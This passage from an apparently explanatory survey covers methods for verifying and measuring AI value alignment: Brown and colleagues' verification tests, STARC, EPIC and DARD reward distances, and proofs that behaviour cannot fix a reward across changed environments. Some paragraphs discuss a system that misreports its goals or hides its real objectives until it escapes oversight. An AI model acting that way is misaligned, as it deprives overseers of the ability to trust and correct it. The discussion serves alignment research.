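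In one example, a robot crosses an island of white squares surrounded by blue water. H gives 50 for reaching the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue one. Two questions are enough to verify any robot with a reward of this form. To pass, the robot must prefer going to the goal over visiting more white squares, and white squares over blue ones.

The guarantee needs one more condition than Brown and colleagues state, because their proof can fail when H has more than one optimal action in a state. Suppose a robot can finish at once for a reward of 1, or enter a side room for 0 and leave it by either of two exits, which H also values at 0. R agrees with H except that it pays 1.5 for the left exit. If the tester's optimal policy for H uses the right exit, the side room appears to be worth 0 under the robot's weights, which is less than 1, so the robot passes. But with γ =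 0.9, the left exit makes the side room worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to the robot, so it goes there and people get 0 instead of 1. The proof is sound if H has only one optimal action in each state.

The number of questions the test needs depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its weights, one query is enough. If it can only give its reward for individual states, the tester needs at most one query for each feature. Asking it to compare trajectories also works. In random grid worlds, these comparisons and direct queries for the weights both classified robots with perfect accuracy. These methods assume truthful answers, so they are less useful for a system that might misreport its goals.

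A tester who can only watch a robot act cannot prove exact alignment from any finite number of observations. A robot that chooses at random between a good action and a bad one will pick the good one ten times in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several approximate tests that check the robot's actions in a few informative states. The most accurate test was nearly perfect in the grid worlds, but it occasionally classified a misaligned robot as aligned.

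They also tested the harder case where people cannot write down H and can only compare trajectories. In a driving simulator, a program with a hidden reward stood in for the person. The best tests built from its answers were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the program had answered. In a pilot study with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on rewards chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The 72% figure is weak evidence either way, because the researchers decided which rewards were truly aligned by judging whether an optimal drive for each looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this method can miss bad behaviour in states that a sensible driver rarely reaches.

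A tester who can build environments needs only two to verify approximate alignment across all environments with the same states. Suppose the rewards are scaled so that, according to H, the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and some other state is worth 0.6. In the first environment, the robot can stay in that third state for ever or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state for ever and a 45% chance of the worst, and an aligned robot stays. In the second environment, the chance of the best state is 65%, and an aligned robot gambles. A robot that makes both choices values the third state between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale.

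If the robot passes for every such state, its scaled reward is within 0.05 of H everywhere. With γ = 0.9, any policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most 0.5. A robot that optimises its own reward can therefore lose at most 1 in return under H, out of a maximum of 10. The tester must know the robot's complete policy in both environments. The robot must also not be indifferent to everything, because a robot with a constant reward could give all the right answers by chance.

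### Later work on verification

*Value Alignment Verification* takes H as given, but people can get H wrong. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes research that found major flaws in the reward functions people had written for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for such functions. A robot aligned with a badly written H may pass every test and still drive badly.

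The invariance condition also applies when the system is described by something other than a reward function. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general hypothesis about the system, which can be a reward function, a preference ordering or a set of rules. Each hypothesis determines a policy, so an evaluator can still check whether all hypotheses that fit the same policy lead to the same verdict.

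Verifying alignment can also require too much computation. Großmann reports that Agarwal proved in 2026 that deciding whether a feed-forward neural network has a non-trivial alignment property for all possible inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. For systems that can run any computation, the question is undecidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly proves that no general procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. The question is decidable for a fixed, finite system, but answering it can still take impractically long. These results also apply to definitions based on policies, so an invariant verdict may still be too hard to compute. They don't contradict the short tests of Brown and colleagues, which assume a known environment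 and a perfectly rational robot.

### Valuing something for its own sake

Philosophers distinguish *final value*, which something has for its own sake, from *instrumental value*, which it has as a means to something else. We can naturally identify final value with the reward for a step and instrumental value with the discounted value of what follows. In the three-state example, shaping can move value freely between the two.

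| Potential at s₁ | Reward for entering s₁ | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| −10 | −9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the agent is indifferent to s₁ itself and goes there only for what comes next. In the second, it values s₁ entirely for its own sake. In the third, it strongly dislikes s₁ but goes there anyway. It makes the same choices in all three cases, even if it optimises noisily, because its choices depend only on the totals.

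In the same way, we can choose a state's potential to set the reward for any one step to any number, as long as the step does not start in a terminal state. The other rewards change to keep behaviour the same. A claim such as "the system wants to be in this state for its own sake" is therefore true for some reward functions in the class and false for others. S′-redistribution adds further ambiguity, as with the cleaning robot that may value either sweeping or a clean room.

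### Whether alignment requires the right motive

If no evidence from behaviour settles what a system values for its own sake, we could leave motives out of the definition of alignment. The obvious objection is that the result would not define alignment at all. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several uses of the word. On one, a system is aligned if it reliably does what people want. On another, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. For researchers who have the second use in mind, good behaviour is not enough, because they worry that a system may hide its real objectives until it can pursue them without interference. They may even object to making a system more reliable, because this would also make a misaligned system more capable.

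Defenders of a definition based on policies can reply that a motive with no effect on any choice cannot matter to safety. The hidden-objective example doesn't refute this, because a system that waits until nobody can stop it has a motive that affects its choices. Its complete policy includes what it does in states where it has escaped oversight, so scoring the policy in every state would expose the motive. But observers rarely see those states. Deception is therefore a reason to distrust incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

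The cleaning robot that values sweeping is a harder case for the reply, because its motive doesn't affect its choices until the brush jams. Anyone who gives the reply must assume that the tested environment includes every kind of choice the system will ever face, since a motive that makes no difference in the test may still affect later choices.

The objection about the dislike of s₁ is much easier to answer. Potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, so the dislike can't change optimal behaviour in any environment if the agent keeps the same discount factor. Someone who still thinks the dislike matters must assume that all the system's choices together leave some fact about its motives undetermined. Reading the reward in a program's code would not establish such a fact, because a programmer could replace that reward with a shaped copy without changing what an exact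 planner does. The objector would have to point to something else, such as an inner experience of dislike, or explain why motives matter for reasons other than safety.

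## Measuring degrees of alignment between reward functions

A yes-or-no verdict does not separate small mistakes from large ones. The assistant program described earlier can finish a task, ask for help or delete the user's files, with H = (1, 0.9, −10). If its reward were (0.9, 1, −10), it would always ask for help. That reward fails both the same-optimum and the same-order definitions, yet people would lose only 0.1 per step. The reward R = (1, −10, 0.9) meets the same-optimum definition, although it ranks deleting files far above asking for help. A measure of a reward's distance from H could distinguish these cases, but only if it ignores differences that don't matter.

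### Why plain numerical distance misleads

Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two rewards, is an unreliable measure of how similarly they rank policies. H and 100H are about 999 apart even though they rank all policies identically, while H/1000 and −H/1000, which rank policies in opposite orders, are only 0.02 apart. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking, but in the three-state example the shaped copy is about 13.5 away from the original reward.

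A better measure would be zero for any two reward functions that rank policies identically, even if they assign different numbers. Such a measure is a *pseudometric* rather than an ordinary metric, which is zero only between identical things. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends pseudometrics for this reason.

### Building the STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of such distances. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the method puts both rewards into a standard form before comparing them.

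The first step removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Both changes add something to the reward, and the possible additions form a linear subspace of the space of all rewards. A linear map c can therefore strip them out, so that c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only by these two changes. One such map is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the expected return from s, under R, of some fixed policy π. Any policy will do. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

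In the three-state example, suppose π takes the direct route and the detour equally often. The values of s₀ and s₁ are then 0.7 and 1, and the map gives −0.2 for the direct route, 0.2 for entering s₁ and 0 for the last step. In the shaped copy, the value of s₁ is 11 instead of 1, but the map gives the same three numbers.

The second step divides c(R) by its length, which removes positive scaling. If c(R) is zero, because the reward favours no policy over any other, it stays zero. The third step measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate use as their standard the version in which c(R) is the shortest reward that shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from R. When neither c(R₁) nor c(R₂) is zero, the distance is

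d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

The assistant program has only one state, so potential shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, and S′-redistribution changes nothing. The shortest version of each reward vector therefore has an average of zero. H and R both have an average of −2.7, and subtracting it gives (3.7, 3.6, −7.3) and (3.7, −7.3, 3.6). Dividing each vector by its length, 8.94, gives (0.41, 0.40, −0.82) and (0.41, −0.82, 0.40). The distance between these is 1.72, half of which is 0.86. By this measure the two rewards are nearly opposite, although they have the same best action.

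### What the distance guarantees

*Regret* is how much human reward people lose when an agent uses one policy instead of another. Suppose training replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ whose return under R is at least as high. A distance is *sound* if the regret of every such switch satisfies

J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_H − min J_H) · d(H, R).

Here J_H(π) is the expected return of π under H, and the factor in brackets is the gap between the best and worst returns any policy can get. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the rewards.

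A distance is *complete* if there is also a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, at least one such switch has a regret of at least L · (max J_H − min J_H) · d(H, R). Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if neither favours any policy over another. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

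The table compares H with several possible rewards for the assistant program. The last column divides the largest regret per step by 11, the gap between the best and worst actions under H.

| Program's reward | Same optimum as H? | Euclidean distance from H | STARC distance from H | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.009, −0.1) | Yes | 10.0 | 0 | 0% |
| (0.9, 1, −10) | No | 0.14 | 0.008 | 1.8% |
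| (0, 0, 0) | No | 10.1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| (1, −10, 0.9) | Yes | 15.4 | 0.86 | Almost 100% |
| (−1, −0.9, 10) | No | 20.2 | 1 | 100% |

The fourth row may seem surprising, because a perfect optimiser of R always finishes the task and so loses nothing. However, the STARC distance also takes account of switches between suboptimal policies, because real training may stop well short of the optimum. For example, a policy that finishes the task 99% of the time and asks for help the other 1% averages 0.89 per step under R, while a policy that always deletes files gets 0.9. Switching from the first to the second would count as progress under R but leave people about 11 per step worse off. Counting such switches makes the distance a strict standard, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition of regret might allow more permissive distances.

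Like the same-order definition, the distance ignores scale, so the reward in the first row is at distance zero even though a noisy optimiser of that reward often deletes files. The inequality allows this because it covers only switches to policies that do at least as well under the program's reward.

Any other sound and complete distance equals STARC up to constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ are two such distances, the largest regret, as a share of the gap, is at least L₁d₁ because d₁ is complete, and at most U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. Both distances are therefore zero for the same pairs of rewards, but they may differ on which of two rewards is closer to H, so some versions may still work better than others in practice.

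### The earlier measures, EPIC and DARD

Before researchers had such distances, they usually judged a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent's behaviour. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a reward like R, which identifies the best option but ranks the others in the wrong order, can pass this test and still fail once the best option becomes unavailable.

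Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares rewards without training an agent. It first replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

which cancels potential shaping. The states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws, so the formula does not use the dynamics. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Gleave and colleagues prove that this distance limits what an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other, even in environments that nobody has tested, provided the sample covers the steps that the two optimal policies take.

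One test of EPIC used a simulated task in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. Two learned rewards were within an EPIC distance of 0.07 of the true reward, and agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced much worse agents. The pattern held when the wall was moved.

They also designed a reward to defeat the method, which matched the true reward except near a false goal, where it was higher than at the real one. When steps were sampled from random movement, which rarely reached the false goal, the measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.017, but agents trained on the designed reward did as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Adding an expert's steps to the sample raised the distance to about 0.4, so a distance estimated from samples can miss differences in places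 the sample rarely covers.

Because EPIC draws states independently, it also evaluates rewards on impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward may give these steps arbitrary values because they never appeared in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment.

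In one test, a reward matched a shaped copy of the true reward on every possible step and was random noise on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64, and its DARD distance was 0. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression, although agents trained on the first did far worse. DARD ranked the two correctly. But DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison.

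Neither measure removes S′-redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC can err in both directions as a result. For example, we can give a tiny reward and its negative the same large S′-redistribution, such as 1,000 for one of two equally likely next states and −1,000 for the other. The two rewards still rank policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance is close to zero because the shared addition makes up nearly all of each. EPIC's guarantee allows this because it limits regret relative to the size of the reward, not to the gap between the best and worst returns. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. DARD has no proven limit on regret, and its formula can still include some impossible steps.

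To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. With Euclidean length used throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Using sums of absolute values instead raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The best of the 223 measures, at 0.876, removed only potential shaping and so was not a STARC distance, but it weighted each step by its probability, which may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution. The experiment favours STARC over the earlier measures, but it is weak evidence about regret between policies that are not optimal, which the theorems also cover.

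### Choosing a threshold for "aligned enough"

To set a threshold, an evaluator can choose the largest tolerable regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns, and divide that share by U. For one state and three actions, we can calculate U by hand. The rescaled rewards are 2d apart, and two policies, written as lists of three probabilities, are at most √2 apart. The regret per step on the rescaled version of H is therefore at most 2√2 · d. The best and worst actions on that scale differ by at least √1.5, so U = 2√2/√1.5, about 2.3.

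If people tolerate a regret of 2% of the gap, the threshold is 0.02/2.3, or about 0.0087. The reward R fails by a wide margin. The reward (0.9, 1, −10) passes, with a distance of 0.0079, even though an agent that optimises it perfectly never finishes a task. The gap of 11 comes almost entirely from the penalty for deleting files, so the difference between finishing and asking for help is negligible by comparison. An evaluator who also cares about ordinary performance should limit the absolute loss too, as the definition of ε-value alignment does.

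For larger environments, an evaluator can obtain a value of U from the proof of soundness. If two rescaled rewards differ by at most δ on any step, any policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the regret on that scale is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The resulting threshold is safe but may be much stricter than necessary. In a small known environment, an evaluator can avoid this excess strictness by computing the largest regret directly with linear programming.

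In large environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the error can be large. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 2. The estimates put four rewards in the expected order of closeness to the true one. But the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when the actual distance is 0. An evaluator can use such estimates to rank candidates, but would have to correct for the error before applying a threshold derived from U.

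Whether the verdict "aligned enough" is the same for every reward that fits the behaviour depends on the evidence. All rewards that fit a noisy optimiser's complete policy are the same distance from H, so they all pass or all fail. When the evidence is optimal actions, the distances can differ. If the assistant program is a perfect optimiser that always finishes the task, the rewards that explain its behaviour lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.86 from H. Skalse and Abate expect the spread to be large in most environments. Unless the threshold is loose enough to admit R, the verdict then depends on which reward the evaluator picks, or on a rule such as judging by the largest possible loss.

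A STARC distance also applies to only one set of dynamics and one discount factor, because S′-redistribution depends on the dynamics and potential shaping depends on the discount factor. EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, but no distance with that property can be complete in every environment. For example, as Gleave and colleagues note, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return and regret is always zero. An evaluator who uses STARC has to recalculate both the distance and U for each new environment, because two rewards at distance 0 in one environment may be as much as 1 apart in another.

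## Repeating the test after the environment changes

Suppose the cleaning robot's brush jams, so sweeping leaves the room dirty. The owner also installs an air filter that clears the room within a step if nobody stirs up the dust, so waiting now leaves the room clean. Before these changes, a reward of 1 for each step spent sweeping ranked policies exactly as H did, and the STARC distance between the two rewards was 0. Now they rank policies in opposite orders, and the distance is 1, the maximum. A robot that maximises H waits at every step and gets a return of 10 under H, while one that maximises the sweeping reward keeps sweeping and gets 0 under H.

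To repeat the test, the evaluator keeps the candidates that fit the old evidence, works out what each favours in the new environment, and compares the results with H. Every candidate got the same verdict in the old room, but the verdict in the new room depends on which candidate is right. The robot's behaviour before the brush jammed doesn't help decide which one is.

The difficulty arises only for a system that adapts to its new environment. If the robot follows the fixed rule "always sweep", the evaluator can put that rule into the new dynamics and score it by H. The score is 0 whatever reward anyone ascribes to the robot. But if the robot makes a new plan, the evaluator has to predict its new policy, and can do so only from a reward. The theorems in this section concern systems that replan in this way, knowing the new environment and optimising the same reward in it. Trained networks may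 fall between the two kinds, and some have stopped pursuing their apparent goals when researchers changed the surroundings.

### Any change of dynamics is enough

The jammed brush and the filter together reverse the effect of both actions. A much smaller change can do as much damage. Let τ₁ be the old dynamics, τ₂ the new ones, R₁ any reward function, and L any function that assigns a number to each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that some S′-redistribution of R₁ under the old dynamics, R₂, satisfies

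E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a), with S′ drawn from τ₂,

for every state and action whose probabilities have changed (Theorem 4.2). Neither the Q-function nor any policy computed from it can tell R₂ from R₁ in the old environment. So wherever the dynamics have changed, the average reward of an action in the new environment can be any number at all. If they have changed everywhere, any policy could be the best one.

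For a given state and action, R₂ has one unknown for each next state. The average of these unknowns under the old probabilities must stay the same, and their average under the new probabilities must equal the target L(s, a). This gives two linear equations, with the old and new probabilities as coefficients. Both lists of probabilities add up to 1, so if they differ, they cannot be multiples of each other. The equations are therefore independent and always have a solution.

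S′-redistribution leaves some evidence about rewards unchanged, including the policies of perfect and noisy optimisers. Skalse and Abate show that, for any such evidence, after any change of dynamics some rewards that fit it equally well have different optimal policies (Theorem 52). Every equivalence class also contains pairs of rewards whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1 (Theorem 53). A change of dynamics in one state is enough. To find such a pair, we can choose an action whose transition probabilities have changed and give it a very large average reward in one candidate and a very large average penalty in the other. These values outweigh everything else in the two rewards, so their standard forms point in almost opposite directions.

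Evidence from the old environment can sometimes show that no candidate meets the same-optimum definition in the new one, but it can never show that every candidate does, because two candidates that disagree about the best policy cannot both have the same optimal policies as H. Suppose an agent's first decision is whether to delete a file, both choices lead to the same next state, and only the later dynamics have changed. If the agent deleted the file before and H is against it, every candidate still favours deleting it, so none meets the definition.

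### The slippery grid

Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a square grid on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. The grid wraps around, so an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. In the old environment the floor is slippery. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square above that one, or the square below it. The other three actions slip in the same way. In the new environment every move works as intended.

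The table gives two rewards of the kind they describe, for an agent that tries to go right.

| Landing square | First reward | Second reward | Probability on the slippery grid | Probability on the reliable grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Up and right | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Down and right | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average on the slippery grid | 1 | 1 | | |
| Average on the reliable grid | 1 | −1 | | |

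Steps to the left have the same rewards with the opposite sign, and steps up or down have none. On the slippery grid, both rewards therefore average 1 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 for going up or down. An agent behaves identically with either reward, even if it optimises noisily. On the reliable grid, the first reward still gives 1 for going right, but the second gives 1 for going left. If H is the first reward and γ = 0.9, an agent with the second always goes left and gets a human return of −10 instead of 10.

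With these particular rewards, a small improvement in the floor would not change the agent's behaviour. If the chance of going straight rises only from 1/3 to 0.35, leaving 0.325 for each diagonal, the second reward's average for going right falls only from 1 to 0.95. But other rewards in the same class are far more sensitive. Suppose a reward gives −79 for a straight step to the right and 41 for each diagonal one. Its average on the slippery grid is also (−79 + 41 + 41)/3 = 1, but on the slightly better floor it is 0.35 × (−79) + 0.65 × 41 = −1, so the agent turns round. For an even smaller improvement, we could find a reward with larger numbers that has the same effect.

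### A different discount factor

Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. In the three-state example, the direct route gives a reward of 0.5. The detour gives 0 and then 1 under the original reward function, or −9 and then 11 under the copy shaped with a potential of −10 at s₁. At γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 under both. At γ = 0.8, it is worth 0.8 under the original and −9 + 0.8 × 11 = −0.2 under the copy, so the agent with the original reward still takes the detour, while the agent with the copy takes the direct route.

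If the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent discounts by γ₂, the detour's value shifts by (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s₁), and a large enough potential can make this shift arbitrarily large. The table gives the detour's value for several potentials. The agent takes the detour whenever its value is above 0.5.

| Discount factor | Original reward | Potential −10 | Potential −40 | Potential 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | 1.8 |
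| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.95 | 0.45 |

All four rewards agree only in the third row. Lowering the discount factor by 0.01 is enough to change the decision when the potential is −40, and raising it to 0.95 is enough when the potential is 10.

Skalse and Abate prove the general result for any evidence that potential shaping leaves unchanged. After any change of discount factor, some of the rewards that fit the evidence have different optimal policies (Theorem 54), and every class of rewards that fit the same evidence contains pairs whose distance comes arbitrarily close to 1 (Theorem 55). The only condition is that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next. Otherwise, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies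 are best.

A change in the environment can change an agent's effective discount factor, γ, even if the agent itself stays the same. An agent that doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of being switched off after each step weighs later rewards as if γ were 0.9. If the chance rises to 20%, it behaves as if γ were 0.8.

The same arithmetic applies when the environment hasn't changed but the evaluator is wrong about it. Skalse and Abate show that if the evaluator assumes even slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount factor, no method based on the usual behavioural models can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one in STARC distance. They find the discount factor result surprising, because developers often choose the value rather arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy.

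### Which equivalences survive which changes

As well as new dynamics or a new discount factor, an agent may face a new starting state, the loss of one of its options, or a penalty that engineers add to its existing reward. Each kind of change breaks some equivalences and leaves others intact. In the table below, each row names a relation between two rewards, and each column names a change. "Yes" means that two rewards related in that way still favour the same policies after the change, from every state the agent can reach.

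| Relation between the rewards | New dynamics | New discount factor | New starting state | An action removed | A penalty added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S′-redistribution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | No | No | Yes | Only if the action was never optimal | No |
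| Mask of unreachable steps | Only if the masked steps stay out of reach | Yes | Only if the masked steps stay out of reach | Yes | Yes |

Two rewards that share an optimum can have different optima once an action is removed. If the assistant program can no longer finish its task, a perfect optimiser of H = (1, 0.9, −10) asks for help, while one with R = (1, −10, 0.9) deletes the user's files. If the program can still press the "finish" button but the button now does something else, the dynamics have changed rather than the available actions, and the first column of the table applies.

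In the three-state example, the detour is worth 0.9 and the direct route 0.5 under R, while under 10R they are worth 9 and 5. Engineers then add a penalty of 2 for entering s₁ to keep the agent out. Under R the detour falls to −1.1, so the agent takes the direct route. Under 10R the detour falls only to 7, which is still more than 5, so the agent still takes it. R and 10R rank all policies identically until someone adds a quantity on a fixed scale. An evaluator who wants to know whether a fine or a safety bonus will work therefore needs evidence about the size of the reward, such as the error rate of a noisy optimiser with a known noise level.

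A new starting state is harmless when the evidence covers the agent's whole policy, because the policy already includes what the agent does there. It can matter when the evidence is only trajectories. Trajectories recorded while a robot was locked in one room don't constrain its reward for what it does in the corridor, and that reward starts to count once the robot gets out. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the old and new environments have very different reachable states. The reward a learning algorithm assigns to the new states then depends mostly on the algorithm's built-in biases.

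The table's rows show which changes the verdict survives under each kind of evidence. The complete policy of a noisy optimiser with a known noise level determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so the verdict survives a new starting state, a missing action and an added penalty, but not new dynamics or a new discount factor. The full set of optimal actions determines the reward function only up to optimality-preserving transformations, so the verdict is sure to survive only one of the five changes, a new starting state.

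### Rewards that agree under all dynamics

Potential shaping and positive scaling both have a "yes" in the first column. Skalse and Abate show in Proposition 86 that, under a demanding notion of agreement, two rewards agree exactly when they differ by these two transformations. Agreement here means that, for any starting state, the two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from that state in the same way, including distributions that no policy could produce in the actual environment.

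The proof resembles the standard argument for utilities in decision theory. It starts with the best and worst trajectories under R₁ from a fixed starting state. Any other trajectory from that state is as good under R₁ as some gamble between those two, such as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. If the ranking of all gambles is the same under R₂, that trajectory and that gamble must also be equally good under R₂. The returns under R₂ are therefore the returns under R₁ times a positive number, plus a constant. The positive number comes from scaling, and the constant, which may differ between starting states, comes from shaping.

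Every policy produces a distribution over trajectories in any environment. So if R differs from H only by shaping and scaling, the two rank all policies identically under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. A system with reward R therefore meets the same-order definition of alignment in every environment with the same states and actions.

The converse fails in a few cases. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an action in state s₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and every other step gives 0. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.5. The two functions do not differ by shaping and scaling, since they would rank some gambles on where the agent lands differently. But a policy controls only how often the agent takes the action, not where it lands. Under any dynamics, both functions give that action a positive average reward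 and everything else 0. Their averages therefore differ only by a positive factor, which depends on the dynamics, and they rank all policies identically. Agreement under all dynamics is therefore slightly more common than Proposition 86 suggests.

Behaviour in one environment can't show that R stands in this relation to H, because it never rules out S′-redistribution. Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories come much closer to showing it. They leave open shaping, scaling and a mask of unreachable steps, and of these only the mask can cause problems under new dynamics.

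### How much the negative result proves

Skalse and Abate stress that the result holds for every true reward, so it doesn't depend on the system having an unusual one. Whatever reward a system has, some other reward fits its behaviour equally well but differs from it substantially after the environment changes. Each class of rewards that fit the same behaviour contains pairs almost 1 apart, so at least one member of such a pair must be about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

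Giving the learning algorithm a preference among the candidates, such as a preference for simple rewards, does not guarantee a correct verdict either. If two systems have different rewards but behave identically, the algorithm receives the same data from both and returns the same answer. If the two rewards lead to different verdicts in the new environment, that answer is wrong for at least one system. Skalse and Abate prove that such a preference never makes an ambiguous source of evidence sufficient to answer a yes-or-no question. The preference helps only if the systems we encounter tend to have the preferred rewards. For example, suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being in a set whose members never lead to different verdicts after the change. If the algorithm picks from that set whenever it can, its verdict is right at least 95% of the time. The theorems do not rule this out,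 because they cover all rewards without considering how likely each one is.

The suspicion is justified in another respect, because the claim that any change is enough, however small, depends on letting rewards grow without limit. Turning the agent round on the slightly better floor took rewards of −79 and 41 in a world where going right was worth 1. If no step's reward exceeds B in size, a change of dynamics can alter an action's average reward by at most B times the sum of the absolute changes in its outcome probabilities. On that floor the changes add up to about 0.033. With B = 2, the average for going right therefore falls by at most 0.07, far too little to make going left the better policy. This holds for every S′-redistribution of the first reward that stays within the bound. Large changes of dynamics remain dangerous, since the reward of −1, 2 and 2 is within the bound and still turns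 the agent round on the reliable grid.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a reward learned from a single noisy expert to transfer to small changes in the dynamics. Theorem 52 rules out such a guarantee when rewards are unrestricted, so one has to exclude the extreme candidates somehow. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with rewards that are bounded, weighted sums of known features and depend only on the state and action. Its test is also more forgiving than requiring the optimal policies to stay the same. It fixes a set of possible dynamics and measures the worst loss, by the expert's true reward, from optimising the learned reward under any of them. An evaluator could test alignment the same way, by listing the environments a system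 might plausibly encounter and finding the largest loss in human reward over all candidate rewards and all those environments.

The theorem about dynamics is also limited to evidence that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. It does not cover noisy comparisons of short fragments, because these reveal the reward of every possible step. On the slippery grid, comparing a straight step to the right with a diagonal one would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. The first reward gives both steps the same value, while the second gives the diagonal step 3 more. Every step possible on the reliable grid is also possible on the slippery one, so comparisons made on the slippery grid would determine what the agent does on the reliable one. Comparisons made on the reliable grid would not determine what it does on the slippery one, because they could not include diagonal steps. If the reward is the AI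 system's own, the comparisons have to come from the system, so the evaluator must trust its answers.

### Restricting rewards to states and actions

The slippery grid example works because each reward depends on where the agent lands. Within one environment, we can replace any such reward R(s, a, s′) with its average over next states, and every policy keeps its expected return. Researchers therefore often treat the choice between such rewards and ones that depend only on the state and action as a formality. But the average depends on the dynamics, so treating the two forms as interchangeable is misleading across several environments. The replacement turns both rewards into the same reward on the slippery grid, where each averages 1 for going right, but into opposite rewards on the reliable grid.

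If we assume instead that the true reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution no longer relates any two different rewards. Such a reward is the same for every next state, so it equals its average over next states, and two such rewards with equal averages must be equal. Theorems 52 and 53 then no longer apply.

Unfortunately, much of the ambiguity comes back through potential shaping. An ordinary shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), depends on the next state and usually takes a reward outside the restricted set. But we can average the term over next states, which is an S′-redistribution, and so bring the reward back inside:

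R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

Skalse and Abate point out in an appendix that the two steps can be used together for any potential Φ, although neither can be used alone. The average in the formula uses the old dynamics, so under new dynamics the added term differs from a shaping term by γ times the difference between the old and new averages of Φ(S′).

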